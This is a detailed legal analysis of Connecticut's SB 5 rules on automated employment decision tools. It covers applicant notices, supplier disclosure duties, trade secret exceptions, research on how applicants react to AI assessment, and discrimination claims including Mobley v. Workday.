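| Use of a tool | We have deployed an automated employment-related decision technology. | Example Accounting uses software to help choose whom to interview and hire. |
| Purpose and decision | It supports efficient, high-quality talent decisions. | The software ranks applications for the job of staff accountant. Recruiters use the ranking to decide which applications to read. |
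| Trade name | SampleRank | The software is called SampleRank. |
| Data and assessment | Professional data, which advanced algorithms assess holistically. | It reads your work history, education, licenses and answers to our questions, compares them with the job description, and gives you a score from 0 to 100. Accounting experience in the past five years and a CPA license raise the score most. Recruiters normally read the 40 applications with the highest scores. We reject the rest without a person reading them. |
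| Sources | You and third parties. | All of this information comes from the résumé and form you send us. The software does not search the internet. |
| Contact | Human Resources, 860-555-0142 | Questions? Call Human Resources at 860-555-0142. |

The vague version probably violates section 10, even though it has an entry for every item and might pass a compliance checklist. An applicant who reads it still does not know which decision is involved, what the software looks for or where the data come from. The jargon alone would not be a violation, because only section 9 requires plain language. It is odd that section 10 does not, since the written notice is the longer and more technical of the two disclosures.

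Employers have a reason to prefer a vague notice, since an informative one would reveal that nobody will read most of the applications. Mintz's *Connecticut is the Latest State to Pass AI Legislation Impacting Employers* (2026) recommends drafting standard templates well before October 2027. A template works for the contact details and the trade name but less well for the assessment, because two firms with the same product need different text if one reads only the top 40 applications and the other reads them all.

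### When the notice must arrive

Section 10 sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision and does not require a separate notice for each decision. One notice on an application form can cover the whole hiring process, as long as it describes every covered tool that will be used to evaluate the applicant. If the accounting firm ranks résumés with one product and later scores recorded interviews with another, the form needs to name both products and describe both kinds of data.

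The same form will not work for a promotion four years later. By then the firm may be using different software, and the data will include performance ratings that did not exist when the person applied. A hiring notice also does not disclose the nature of a promotion decision. An employer could instead give each employee an annual notice listing the tools it uses for promotion, discipline and dismissal. Section 10 probably permits this if the list is still accurate when the decision is made. Many employers will also like annual notices because a notice sent just before a round of dismissals would alert everyone that dismissals are coming.

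A notice that applicants must scroll past to submit the form satisfies section 10, but posting it elsewhere on the company's website, such as through a link in the footer of a careers page, may not. The employer must "provide" the notice "to such employee or applicant", and elsewhere the Act treats posting and providing as different. Section 5 requires chatbot operators to "post" their safety protocols online, while section 2 lets AI developers choose between displaying a workplace notice and giving each covered employee a written one.

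If a filter rejects applicants instantly, the employer has to show them the notice before they submit the form, and preferably before they answer the question the filter uses. For example, if a filter rejects an applicant two seconds after she applies because she answered that she has no driver's license, a notice in the confirmation email comes too late. When people apply through a job board, the employer may not control the form. It can then put the notice in the job advertisement, have the board display it, or email the notice to each applicant before the software processes their application.

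Under SB 5, an employer can give notice in good time for the decision but after it has gathered the data. SB 435 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) would have required written notice before the employer collected any personal data for such software to process. SB 5 has no such rule, so the warehouse that scores its pickers can wait to notify them until it is about to choose whom to dismiss.

### What the person does not receive

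A rejected applicant to the accounting firm gets nothing further under the Act. She will know that software ranked the applications, but not where it ranked her. Sections 7 to 12 don't require the firm to explain the rejection, because lawmakers dropped that requirement from the bill. They also give her no right to opt out of the software and still be considered, to see the data it used, to correct a mistake such as a two-year job read as two months, or to have a person review the result. SB 435 would have given her an appeal with human review, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026).

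SB 5's rules on covered tools do not provide for explanations of adverse decisions, correction rights or an appeal with human review. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* (2026) incorrectly lists all three as part of the Act. An employer may offer them voluntarily, and the model notice could include a line about whom to call with a correction, but applicants have no legal basis to demand them under SB 5.

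### Whether disclosure drives applicants away

Employers may fear that good candidates will leave once they learn that AI will judge them. Avery and colleagues tested this with real applicants. In 2024 they advertised three technology jobs across the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned 2,535 of the applicants to answer interview questions in an audio or video recording. They told about half of this group that AI would evaluate the recording, and the rest that the hiring team would.

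Completion was 3 percentage points lower among those who expected AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 1, so it rules out a large loss of applicants but not a modest one. The recorded format reduced completion far more. Only 40 percent of the people invited to record an interview completed it, compared with 68 percent of a small group invited to a live video call and 85 percent of a control group who only had to click a link to confirm their interest. If an employer loses applicants after adding both a recorded interview and an AI notice, the interview is the more likely cause. However, these applicants read only a short statement about who would evaluate them. A notice that also said a low score would end their application before anyone read it might put more people off.

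Live AI interviews did better in a larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

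| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Survey respondents reporting gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. They rated the experience about as highly as the others did, though they found the conversation less natural. Among applicants who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. The study's 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists convenience, perceived fairness and a more standardized process among the researchers' suggested reasons for the preference.

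The most useful figure for section 9 is the 5 percent of applicants who ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. It suggests that employers lose few candidates in this kind of job by telling them at the start that the interviewer is an AI. But every AI interview began with this statement, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. The experiment also provides little evidence about applicants for senior jobs, or about interviews that software scores as well as conducts.

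### Whether people present themselves differently

Applicants who stay may still change how they behave. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people who expect AI to assess them emphasize their analytical side and play down intuition and feeling. They do this because they believe AI values analytical traits more than human assessors do.

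In one study, 1,138 people answered questions about their approach to tasks, on a scale where 7 was the most analytical. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected AI. They answered again at least four days later, many of them expecting a different assessor. If an employer had accepted only scores above 6, 27 percent of participants would have passed with an AI assessor and failed with a human one. That figure probably overstates the effect of expecting AI, because people's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, and with a strict cutoff even a small change can decide whether someone passes.

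Nobody in that study was applying for a real position. Other studies in the series used real applications, for places in a research pool, and found the same shift. The researchers also posted two versions of a real freelance job as an event planner, one mentioning assessment by AI and the other by a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and the average was 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human version. The difference was in the same direction as in the other studies, although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the platform.

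Connecticut notices will often describe a mixed process, in which software ranks applicants and a recruiter decides. Goergen and colleagues tested this arrangement with 2,370 people, who ranked eight traits by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical traits, so a lower total meant that people described themselves as more analytical. The median total was 18 for people who expected only AI and 20 for those who expected only a human. It was 19 for those who expected AI first and a human at the end, so mentioning the human reduced the effect but did not remove it.

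The notice itself may distort the assessment, which seems to weigh against disclosure, but applicants also form beliefs about who is assessing them when they are told nothing. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 real candidates who had taken a game-based hiring test from a company that did not mention who assessed them. The candidates leaned toward thinking it was an algorithm, and those who suspected this more strongly reported adjusting their behavior slightly more.

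A more informative notice may even help. In another of the studies, some participants first wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then described themselves much as people who expected a human evaluator did. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, the researchers advise employers to disclose their use of AI and say explicitly what it evaluates. This advice fits the fourth item of the Connecticut notice well, but nobody in the study read an accurate description of a real product.

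Accurate descriptions can also help applicants tailor their answers to the tool. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviews based on Reddit comments and interviews with applicants, found 41 Reddit users and nine interviewees who said they deliberately used certain keywords. Some commenters had language models write their answers. Applicants did this with little official information, so keeping descriptions vague doesn't prevent it. Employers can limit the problem by describing criteria that are hard to fake. For example, a notice that a CPA license raises the score is hard to exploit because the firm can check the license.

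Current employees may also react to being told about these tools. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real work task online and told them whether AI or humans would judge the result. Those who expected AI produced more, but their work was worse than that of others who produced the same amount. They also used outside tools more often, although this did not seem to explain the difference. Employees who are told that software will inform promotions might shift toward volume in the same way, especially if the notice doesn't say what the software measures.

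### Whether notice helps the person who receives it

The case for notice is clearest for people who have a specific reason to act on it. For example, an applicant who stutters might learn, a week before her interview, that software will score the pace of her speech. She could then ask for a written interview, since disability law already requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. Without the notice, she would not know to ask. But the notice has to be specific and early to be useful to her. She would not learn about the pace scoring from a notice that algorithms will assess her "interview data", and a disclosure at the start of the call would leave her little time to arrange an alternative. The Act does not require employers to mention accommodation in either disclosure or to pause the process while they consider a request.

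Notice can also lead to a discrimination complaint. An older applicant rejected by the accounting firm may suspect bias without knowing what caused it. The notice names the product and describes what raises its scores. If recent experience raises the score most, he has a plausible theory about why older people who have been out of work do badly. But he lacks evidence, because he does not know his own score or anyone else's, and the Act does not entitle him to either.

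Critics can fairly object that most recipients have no such use for the information. Someone who applies for 50 jobs may receive 50 notices, and the only way to avoid the software is to withdraw. In the Philippines, 5 percent of applicants refused to talk to the voice agent. In Connecticut, section 9 would ensure that such applicants knew they were dealing with software, but it would not entitle them to a human interviewer.

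A right to opt out could hurt some applicants, because an employer could draw conclusions from the choice. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modeled this with data from the same hiring process. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes their results. Workers gain from choosing their interviewer if firms ignore the choice. If firms treat it as a signal, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones end up worse off than under random assignment, even when everyone understands what is going on. An opt-out would therefore protect weaker applicants better if the people making hiring decisions could not see who had used it.

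Some research also supports human review after a rejection. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organization. Better reactions do not show that decisions improved, and a manager who merely confirms the software's choice would give applicants false comfort. Still, review gives a rejected applicant a chance at a different result, which notice alone cannot do.

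On balance, the objection about power is right for the typical applicant, who will apply whether or not they read the notice. The notices may do more good through their effect on employers. An employer that must describe how its software treats a low score has to find out first, and some may change a practice they would be embarrassed to describe. No experiment has tested this effect.

The tool's trade name could matter most. It tells one rejected applicant little, but a lawyer or journalist who collects notices from many employers could discover that a single product screens much of a local job market. Collecting them would be slow, since the Act does not require employers to file their notices with the state or publish them. Employers may also fail to send the notices, judging by New York City's experience with a similar rule.

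## What software suppliers must provide and what may be withheld

Section 8 of SB 5, as enacted, requires the developer to give the employer, as deployer, "all information that such deployer requires" for the interaction disclosure and the pre-decision notice. The employer can write much of the pre-decision notice without help, since it knows which job it is filling, what its recruiters do with a low score and which number applicants should call. But it may need the developer to explain which data the software uses, where all the data come from and how the software turns them into a score.

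The duty is narrower than the word "all" suggests because it is tied to those two disclosures. According to LexBlog (2026), suppliers should expect to explain how their tools work, what data they use, what outputs they generate and how those outputs may influence decisions. Most of this follows from the notice's six items, although an employer usually knows better than its supplier how much recruiters rely on a score. Section 8 does not entitle the employer to error rates, details of training data or the results of bias tests, because neither disclosure has to contain them. An employer that wants a supplier's test results in case of a discrimination complaint should ask for them in the contract.

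Section 8 sets no deadline or format, and the employer does not have to ask for the information first. The timing follows from section 10, since the employer needs it before making a decision. The duty probably continues after the sale for the same reason, because if an update changes what the software looks for, the employer can no longer write an accurate notice from the old description.

### Products that nobody sold for hiring

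A developer must provide information only if the tool was "advertised, marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed" to materially influence a covered decision. The committee version, File 338 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), had no such limit. It might have required a chatbot company to provide information to every Connecticut manager who used its product to compare candidates, even if the company did not know of this use.

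Any one item on the list creates the duty, because the items are joined by "or". A supplier whose license forbids use in hiring still has the duty if its website advertises résumé ranking. Products advertised only as a way to "organize" applications are harder cases because, as LexBlog points out, the Act does not define "materially influence". Even so, a supplier that includes a ranking button in such a product would have trouble denying that it configured the product to influence hiring.

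"Configured" is the most troublesome word in the list, because section 8 does not specify who must do the configuring. The omission matters most when an employer adapts a general product for its own use.

### Who develops a chatbot adapted to rank candidates

Suppose an insurance brokerage in Stamford subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot. Its HR manager writes standing instructions to score each résumé from 1 to 10, adds a dozen résumés of successful past hires as examples, and connects the chatbot to the applications mailbox. The brokerage interviews only people who score 8 or more. The chatbot is now a covered tool, and the brokerage is its deployer. Under section 7, a developer is anyone doing business in Connecticut who develops a covered tool or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one.

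The chatbot company built the underlying technology, so it may count as a developer even though the brokerage's use brought the chatbot under the Act. If the company never promoted the product for hiring, the marketing limit should relieve it of any duty to provide information. Read literally, however, the limit might not protect the company, because the brokerage configured the chatbot to influence hiring. LexBlog assumes that only the supplier's own marketing or configuration counts. That reading is more sensible because the company cannot describe instructions it has never seen.

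The brokerage may be a developer too. It certainly acted intentionally, but the Act does not define "substantially". The brokerage can argue that it changed only what goes into the model, not the model itself. But the scores also depend on the instructions and examples, which the brokerage wrote or chose. Retraining the model on its own hiring records would weaken its position further. Mintz advises businesses to work out whether they are deployers, developers or both.

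If only the brokerage uses the setup, the answer hardly matters under section 8, because the brokerage would have to give the information only to itself. The answer matters more if the brokerage shares the setup with separately incorporated affiliates. Each affiliate that uses it becomes a deployer, and the brokerage might then have to give each one the information for its notices, including the main criteria in the instructions.

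A startup that builds a résumé ranker on another company's language model and sells it to employers is clearly a developer. It must inform its customers, but the model company does not have to inform the startup under section 8, which requires disclosure only to deployers. Section 4, on companion chatbots, explicitly excludes a business that supplies a model to others without solely determining how they use it. Section 7 has no such exclusion, so a model company would have to argue that it did not develop the covered tool or that the marketing limit protects it. The rules may change, since section 18 requires the state's new AI working group to propose legislation on general-purpose models.

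### Information that may not exist

King and Ray, writing for the employment law firm Littler, identify a gap in section 8. The Act does not list any types of information that developers must create, so what an employer needs may not exist. They add that it is unclear whether a supplier would then have to create it on request. (They also start the supplier's duty in October 2026, a year too early.)

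The wording can be read either way on whether a supplier must produce information it does not already have. To "provide" information usually means to hand over what one has, and the Act contains no separate duty to test or document a tool. But under section 8 the duty depends on what the employer "requires", and a supplier should not be able to reduce its obligations by keeping poor records. A reasonable middle position is that a supplier must write down what its staff know or could find out with modest effort, but need not commission new research.

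On that reading, the gap is fairly small for most notices. Engineers who built a ranker with fixed criteria can describe those criteria. If a tool uses a language model, nobody may be able to explain why one applicant scored 71 and another 74, but section 10 does not require that explanation. The supplier can still describe the instructions, the inputs and the scale. The gap is more serious when the builders of old software have left, or when a product contains purchased components whose maker will not explain them.

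Mintz recommends reviewing supplier agreements to make sure they require the necessary information. Section 12 rules out private lawsuits over violations of section 8, so an employer whose supplier refuses to cooperate can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the Act. If the contract requires the information, the employer can sue for breach of contract. A good clause would list the data and their sources, describe the scoring in words that applicants can understand, and require delivery well before October 2027. It would also require the supplier to send a new description before any update that makes the old one wrong. A six-person restaurant can't negotiate such terms with a national job board, so it will depend on the statutory duty and on whatever the job board gives all its customers.

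### Contracts that move the notice duties to the supplier

Under section 8, a developer may also agree to take over the employer's disclosure duties. The contract must be binding and must "clearly set forth" which duties the developer has assumed. A promise to give the section 9 disclosure at the start of every chat would be clear enough, but a promise of "reasonable assistance with compliance" would not.

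This arrangement works well for the interaction disclosure, because the supplier often controls the chatbot's opening message. The pre-decision notice is harder to delegate, because the supplier would need facts that only the employer has, such as how many applications the employer's recruiters read. The Act does not require the employer to share these facts, so the contract should require it.

Only a developer can assume the duties under this provision. If an employer pays a reseller or payroll company to send the notices, and that company neither built nor substantially modified the tool, the employer keeps the legal duty.

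The Act has no rule on who is liable if a developer agrees to send all the notices and then fails to do so. For example, a fault might stop the notices for three months while the employer rejects 600 applicants. LexBlog says that employers remain "ultimately responsible", but no provision of the Act states this. Ordinary contract law gives this view some support, because a person who delegates a duty usually remains liable unless the person owed the duty agrees otherwise, and the applicants have not agreed.

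The wording of sections 9 and 10 suggests that an employer no longer owes a duty that its supplier has validly assumed. Both sections begin with an exception for contracts under section 8, which would have little effect if the employer kept full responsibility. But the sections impose their duties only on "a deployer", so if the employer is released, the attorney general would have to argue that a developer that assumes those duties violates the same sections when it fails to perform them. A court should accept that argument, since otherwise a contract could leave nobody responsible to the state.

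According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, SB 435 would have made the employer and the developer jointly liable for violations, and a contract could not have waived that liability. SB 5 has neither rule. Until a court decides who is liable, an employer that transfers its duties should check that the notices are sent and ask the supplier to cover the cost of any failure.

### What counts as a trade secret

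Section 11 provides that nothing in sections 8 to 10 requires anyone to disclose a trade secret or information "otherwise protected from disclosure under state or federal law". This exception lets suppliers withhold such information from employers, and employers withhold it from applicants. The second category might cover records that a privacy statute makes confidential. A confidentiality clause alone probably doesn't qualify, because otherwise a supplier and an employer could avoid the notice rules by agreeing to keep everything secret.

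For trade secrets, the Act uses the definition in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Uniform Trade Secrets Act*. It covers information such as a formula, program, method or process that meets two conditions:

1. The information has actual or potential economic value because it is not generally known to others who could profit from it, and they could not readily discover it by proper means.
2. Someone makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

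This test applies to specific pieces of information, so a supplier cannot treat its whole product as secret just because one part is. The notes published with the statute cite a Connecticut decision holding that not every component of a secret business plan is necessarily a trade secret. The table applies the test to a typical résumé ranker.

| Information | Probably a trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
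| Trade name | No | The supplier sells the product under that name. |
| Categories of data, such as education | Rarely | Customers can usually see what the software reads. |
| An unusual outside source of data | Possibly | A competitor could copy it. |
| The main things that raise a score | Doubtful | The supplier may advertise them, and customers may discover them by trying sample résumés. |
| Exact weights, code or detailed instructions to a model | Yes, if the supplier guards them | A competitor could use them to build a similar product. |

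A supplier's own documentation can therefore defeat a claim of secrecy. If a public help page explains that a ranking tool compares job titles and skills with the job description, the supplier cannot withhold that fact from an employer as a trade secret.

Anyone who withholds information under section 11 must send a notice to the person who would otherwise have received it. The notice must say that information is being withheld and give the basis for withholding it. A supplier that withholds information from an employer must therefore notify the employer. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research describes the notice as going to the employee or applicant, but that is correct only when the employer withholds the information.

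Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* tells employers that the notice must also identify what they are withholding. Section 11 does not expressly require this, but it is hard to give a meaningful basis for withholding something without indicating what it is. A notice such as "We are not disclosing the exact weight of each criterion, because it is our supplier's trade secret" should satisfy either reading, but "Some details are confidential" is risky.

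### When the supplier will not explain the score

In the earlier example of the accounting firm that ranks 400 applications with SampleRank, the supplier tells the firm what data the software reads and what it compares that data with. The supplier refuses to explain how the software calculates the score and sends the firm a notice claiming a trade secret.

The firm must still tell applicants how their data "will be assessed in reaching a decision". Section 10 has no exception for employers whose suppliers won't cooperate. If the formula really is a trade secret, section 11 lets the firm withhold it, but the firm must disclose the rest, including what happens to applicants with low scores.

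The Act is less clear about whether the firm must tell applicants that information is missing. Section 11 requires a notice from a person who "withholds" information, and the firm could argue that it can't withhold a formula it never had. The supplier doesn't have to notify applicants either, because it withheld the formula from the firm. Read this way, the Act would allow a notice with an unexplained gap. The firm can avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to its notice: "The company that makes SampleRank treats the exact scoring formula as a trade secret and has not given it to us."

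The supplier may also refuse to name the factors that matter most. The firm could then test the software with invented résumés and might find, for example, that adding a CPA license raises the score by 15 points. The trade secrets statute's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. It does not list ordinary testing by a paying customer, although a contract that forbids testing or publishing the results could change the analysis. If a few trials reveal the effect of a CPA license, that is also evidence that the information is readily discoverable and was never a trade secret.

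The firm takes a risk if it accepts the supplier's trade secret claim without checking it. Section 11 protects information that is actually a trade secret, and it has no defense for an employer that honestly but wrongly believed its supplier. The firm could ask the supplier to justify the claim, or to promise in the contract to pay if the claim proves wrong. If the firm cannot learn enough to write even a general description, the safe course is to stop using the score.

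### Objections from unions and the technology industry

Unions saw the exception as a way around the notice rules. According to the General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on SB 5, the Connecticut AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, asked lawmakers to remove what it called a trade-secret loophole. The Labor and Public Employees Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) records that the federation made the same request about SB 435, and that the teachers' union AFT Connecticut warned that employers would claim trade secrets when workers asked how a system worked. SB 435 kept the exception but, unlike SB 5, barred anyone from withholding information that people needed to exercise their rights under the bill.

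Suppliers have a legitimate interest in keeping formulas and code secret, because a competitor could apply for a job just to read the notice. But the notice still needs to give applicants some idea of what the software assesses, and the two-part test should ensure that it does if the attorney general enforces the test.

Technology companies disagreed about an early draft of SB 5. The trade association CCIA (2026), which called the bill overly broad, argued in March that civil rights and consumer protection laws already covered many of the risks, and it opposed "expansive new liability regimes" for AI developers. Its detailed objections concerned companion chatbots, AI-generated media and the largest models. Rock Vitale, whose company Easie helps businesses adopt AI, supported the bill. He told the General Law Committee that people should know when AI plays a part in a decision about their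 livelihood.

The rules on what suppliers may withhold could change again, because Section 18 also directs the AI working group to review Connecticut's trade secret protections and recommend changes. The group's voting members include representatives of companies that develop AI and companies that use it.

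## Discrimination complaints when software took part in the decision

Since October 1, 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defeat a discrimination complaint by pointing out that it used a covered tool. Sections 13 and 14 of SB 5 add this rule to two older statutes. They do not create a new kind of discrimination or a new penalty, so the rule's effect depends largely on what employers could argue before it took effect.

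### Whether "the software decided" was ever a defense

There is little sign that "the AI made the decision" was a legal defense before SB 5, though Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls Connecticut the first state to remove it. Schwartz (2026), in *AI Bill Passes General Assembly; Broad Workforce Bill Follows*, writes more cautiously that the bill "clarifies" that this is not a defense.

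Federal courts rejected similar arguments long before AI hiring software was sold. In 1978 the Supreme Court wrote that employers cannot avoid responsibility by "delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells". In 1982 the federal appeals court whose region includes Connecticut held that an employer could not protect a discriminatory benefits plan by letting an outside company run it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on both decisions in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a supplier of hiring software. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) found nothing in the federal statutes that treats handing a task to software differently from handing it to a person. That ruling does not bind Connecticut courts, but they usually look to federal law when they interpret the state's employment discrimination statute.

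Employers accused of intentional discrimination can probably still argue that nobody meant to discriminate. At a hearing in *Mobley*, the judge described a supplier whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The new sentence in section 13 doesn't clearly change this. The complainant has to prove intent, and an employer that denies knowing what its software did is disputing that proof, not raising a separate defense. A court would probably want clearer wording before it dropped the requirement to prove intent.

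The sentence may matter more when an employer has to give its reason for a rejection. The change is modest, but it could stop the employer from offering an unexplained score as its only reason. Suppose the accounting firm from the earlier examples turns down a 58-year-old and says only that SampleRank gave him 41 out of 100. He can now argue that the score alone is not an adequate reason and that the firm must explain what the score measured. The firm can still say that he lacked a CPA license and that the job required one, since that defense concerns the job, not the software. Section 13 also keeps the existing exception for "a bona fide occupational qualification or need".

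### Which complaints the sentence covers

Section 13 reprints a list of 13 kinds of discriminatory practice. The rule that using an automated tool is not a defense applies only to complaints under subdivision (1), which covers employers. The subdivisions on employment agencies and labor unions have no such rule. Section 14 has the same limit for complaints about sexual orientation and civil union status.

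An employment agency that uses software to choose whom to refer might argue that the legislature deliberately left it a defense. The argument should fail if the defense never existed, because leaving agencies out of a clarification does not create one. The drafters could still have prevented the argument by applying the sentence to the whole list. The sentence also does not apply to the separate subdivisions on retaliation, job advertising and pregnancy, although a woman rejected because of pregnancy may be able to complain of sex discrimination under subdivision (1).

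Subdivision (1) covers discrimination "by the employer or the employer's agent", so an employer may be liable for what a software supplier does on its behalf. It is less clear whether the supplier is also liable. Subdivision (5) forbids "any person" to aid or abet discrimination, which could include a supplier, but the *Mobley* plaintiff had trouble using a California law with almost the same wording.

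### How much anti-bias testing counts

The Commission or a court "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing "or similar proactive efforts". The relevant factors, listed in Sections 13 and 14, are the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them. California has a similar rule.

Because the Act says "may", whoever decides the case also decides how much weight to give the evidence. An employer that tested its software carefully can still lose, and the Act does not presume discrimination if an employer never tested its software. Schwartz tells employers to test anyway but warns that such steps "do not create a safe harbor".

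The evidence can also help the complainant. Suppose the accounting firm's own test in March shows that SampleRank ranks older applicants much lower, and the firm's "response thereto" is to keep using it unchanged until December. That would not by itself prove that the firm wanted to exclude older people, but it would make any claim that the firm didn't know about the disparity much harder to believe. An employer might therefore prefer not to test, which is a weakness in a rule that neither requires testing nor makes it a defense. But an employer that does not test has no results of its own to offer when a complainant produces statistics.

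Section 14 limits testing evidence to cases about software, while section 13 can be read to allow it in other cases. Section 14 first describes an action "involving" a covered tool and then refers to efforts to avoid "such discriminatory practice". The equivalent sentence in section 13 doesn't tie the evidence to software. An employer accused of discriminating against Black applicants in ordinary interviews could therefore cite section 13 when it offers a review of its interviewers' past decisions as evidence. The difference looks accidental, and it may have little practical effect because tribunals could already consider relevant evidence of this kind before SB 5.

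### Intentional discrimination and discriminatory effects

An employer's testing of its software affects disparate treatment and disparate impact claims differently. In a typical disparate treatment case, the complainant must first show that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified, suffered an adverse decision such as a rejection, and has some reason to suspect discrimination, such as the employer's choice of a less qualified younger person. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the decision. If it does, the complainant must persuade the tribunal that the real reason was discriminatory. Connecticut courts have largely borrowed this sequence from federal law. Evidence that the employer tested its software and fixed problems may help its defense in such a case, because it suggests that the employer was trying to treat people equally.

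Good intentions help an employer much less against a disparate impact claim. The *Mobley* order lists three things a complainant must show under federal law: a significant disparity affecting a protected group, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them. Suppose 100 of the accounting firm's 400 applicants are over 50, and 4 of them (4 percent) reach the top 40, compared with 36 of the 300 younger applicants (12 percent). If the complainant can trace that gap to the points SampleRank gives for recent experience, the firm will have to justify the criterion by the needs of the job. The complainant may still win by showing that another method would serve the firm as well with less effect on older people. Employers have an easier defense under federal age law, where they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Section 13 lists age alongside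 race without providing that easier defense, although a Connecticut court might follow the federal rule.

Section 13 does not mention disparate impact and bans only acts done "because of" a trait, but Connecticut's Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact as a form of employment discrimination under state law. The new sentence on testing fits that view, because anti-bias tests usually compare results between groups, and those comparisons would be much less relevant if only intent mattered.

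### Why state law matters more since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports the order and adds that the EEOC deleted its guidance on measuring the effects of hiring algorithms.

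The order did not repeal any statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims in federal court, as the *Mobley* plaintiffs have done, but they can no longer expect help from the EEOC. That help matters particularly in cases about software, because a program can rank older applicants lower without anyone intending it, and few rejected applicants can afford the data and statistics needed to prove the effect. Connecticut's Commission enforces state law and is not bound by the president's order.

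State law also covers more employers. The main federal statutes apply to employers with at least 15 workers, or 20 for age discrimination, while Connecticut's applies to those with one or more. Section 13 also expressly covers an employer's refusal to hire because of age, which gives job applicants a firmer basis for age claims than federal law does. Two federal appeals courts have held that the federal age statute lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. The judge in *Mobley* disagreed, and did so again in a March 2026 ruling reported by HR Dive.

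### A complaint from filing to court

Sections 13 and 14 leave the complaint procedure as it was. For the rejected 58-year-old, it would run roughly as follows:

1. **Filing.** He files a written complaint with the Commission. For acts since October 2019, the ordinary deadline has been 300 days after the discriminatory act.
2. **Answer and review.** The firm answers the complaint, and the Commission decides whether to dismiss it or keep it.
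3. **Mediation and investigation.** If the Commission keeps the complaint, it tries to settle the dispute. If that fails, an investigator gathers evidence and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred.
4. **Hearing.** If there is reasonable cause and still no settlement, the case can go to a public hearing before a human rights referee.
5. **Court.** He can instead ask the Commission to release the case, normally once 180 days have passed since he filed. He then has 90 days from receiving the release to sue, and must generally do so within two years of the original complaint.

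Complainants should confirm the current deadlines with the Commission, because missing the first one usually ends the case. An applicant who learns 14 months after a rejection that a program ranked him may already have missed it, and until October 2027 the Act doesn't require the firm to tell him.

The investigation may produce his score, other applicants' scores and the settings the firm chose, which the notice rules do not provide. The trade secret exception in section 11 limits only what sections 8 to 10 require, so it gives a supplier no special right to withhold evidence in a discrimination case. A tribunal can, however, order the parties to keep a formula confidential.

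If the applicant wins before the referee, the referee can order the employer to stop the practice and to hire him, with or without back pay. Earnings from another job reduce back pay, so it could be small if he found work soon. A court can also award punitive damages and attorney's fees. Subdivision (4) of section 13 bans retaliation against anyone for filing a complaint, which matters most to current employees.

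The firm's records may not show which applicants were over 50, because subdivision (12) generally bars employers from asking for a person's age, date of birth or graduation dates on an initial application. A statistician might have to estimate ages from the graduation years that some applicants put on their résumés.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his résumé listed 1995 as his graduation year. According to his complaint, he applied from 2017 onward for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems, and every one rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise that closely matched the work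 he was already doing there as a contractor.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers that used its screening tools, in federal court in California in February 2023. He claimed that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In January 2024 the court dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it. The EEOC then supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), a year before the president's order on disparate impact.

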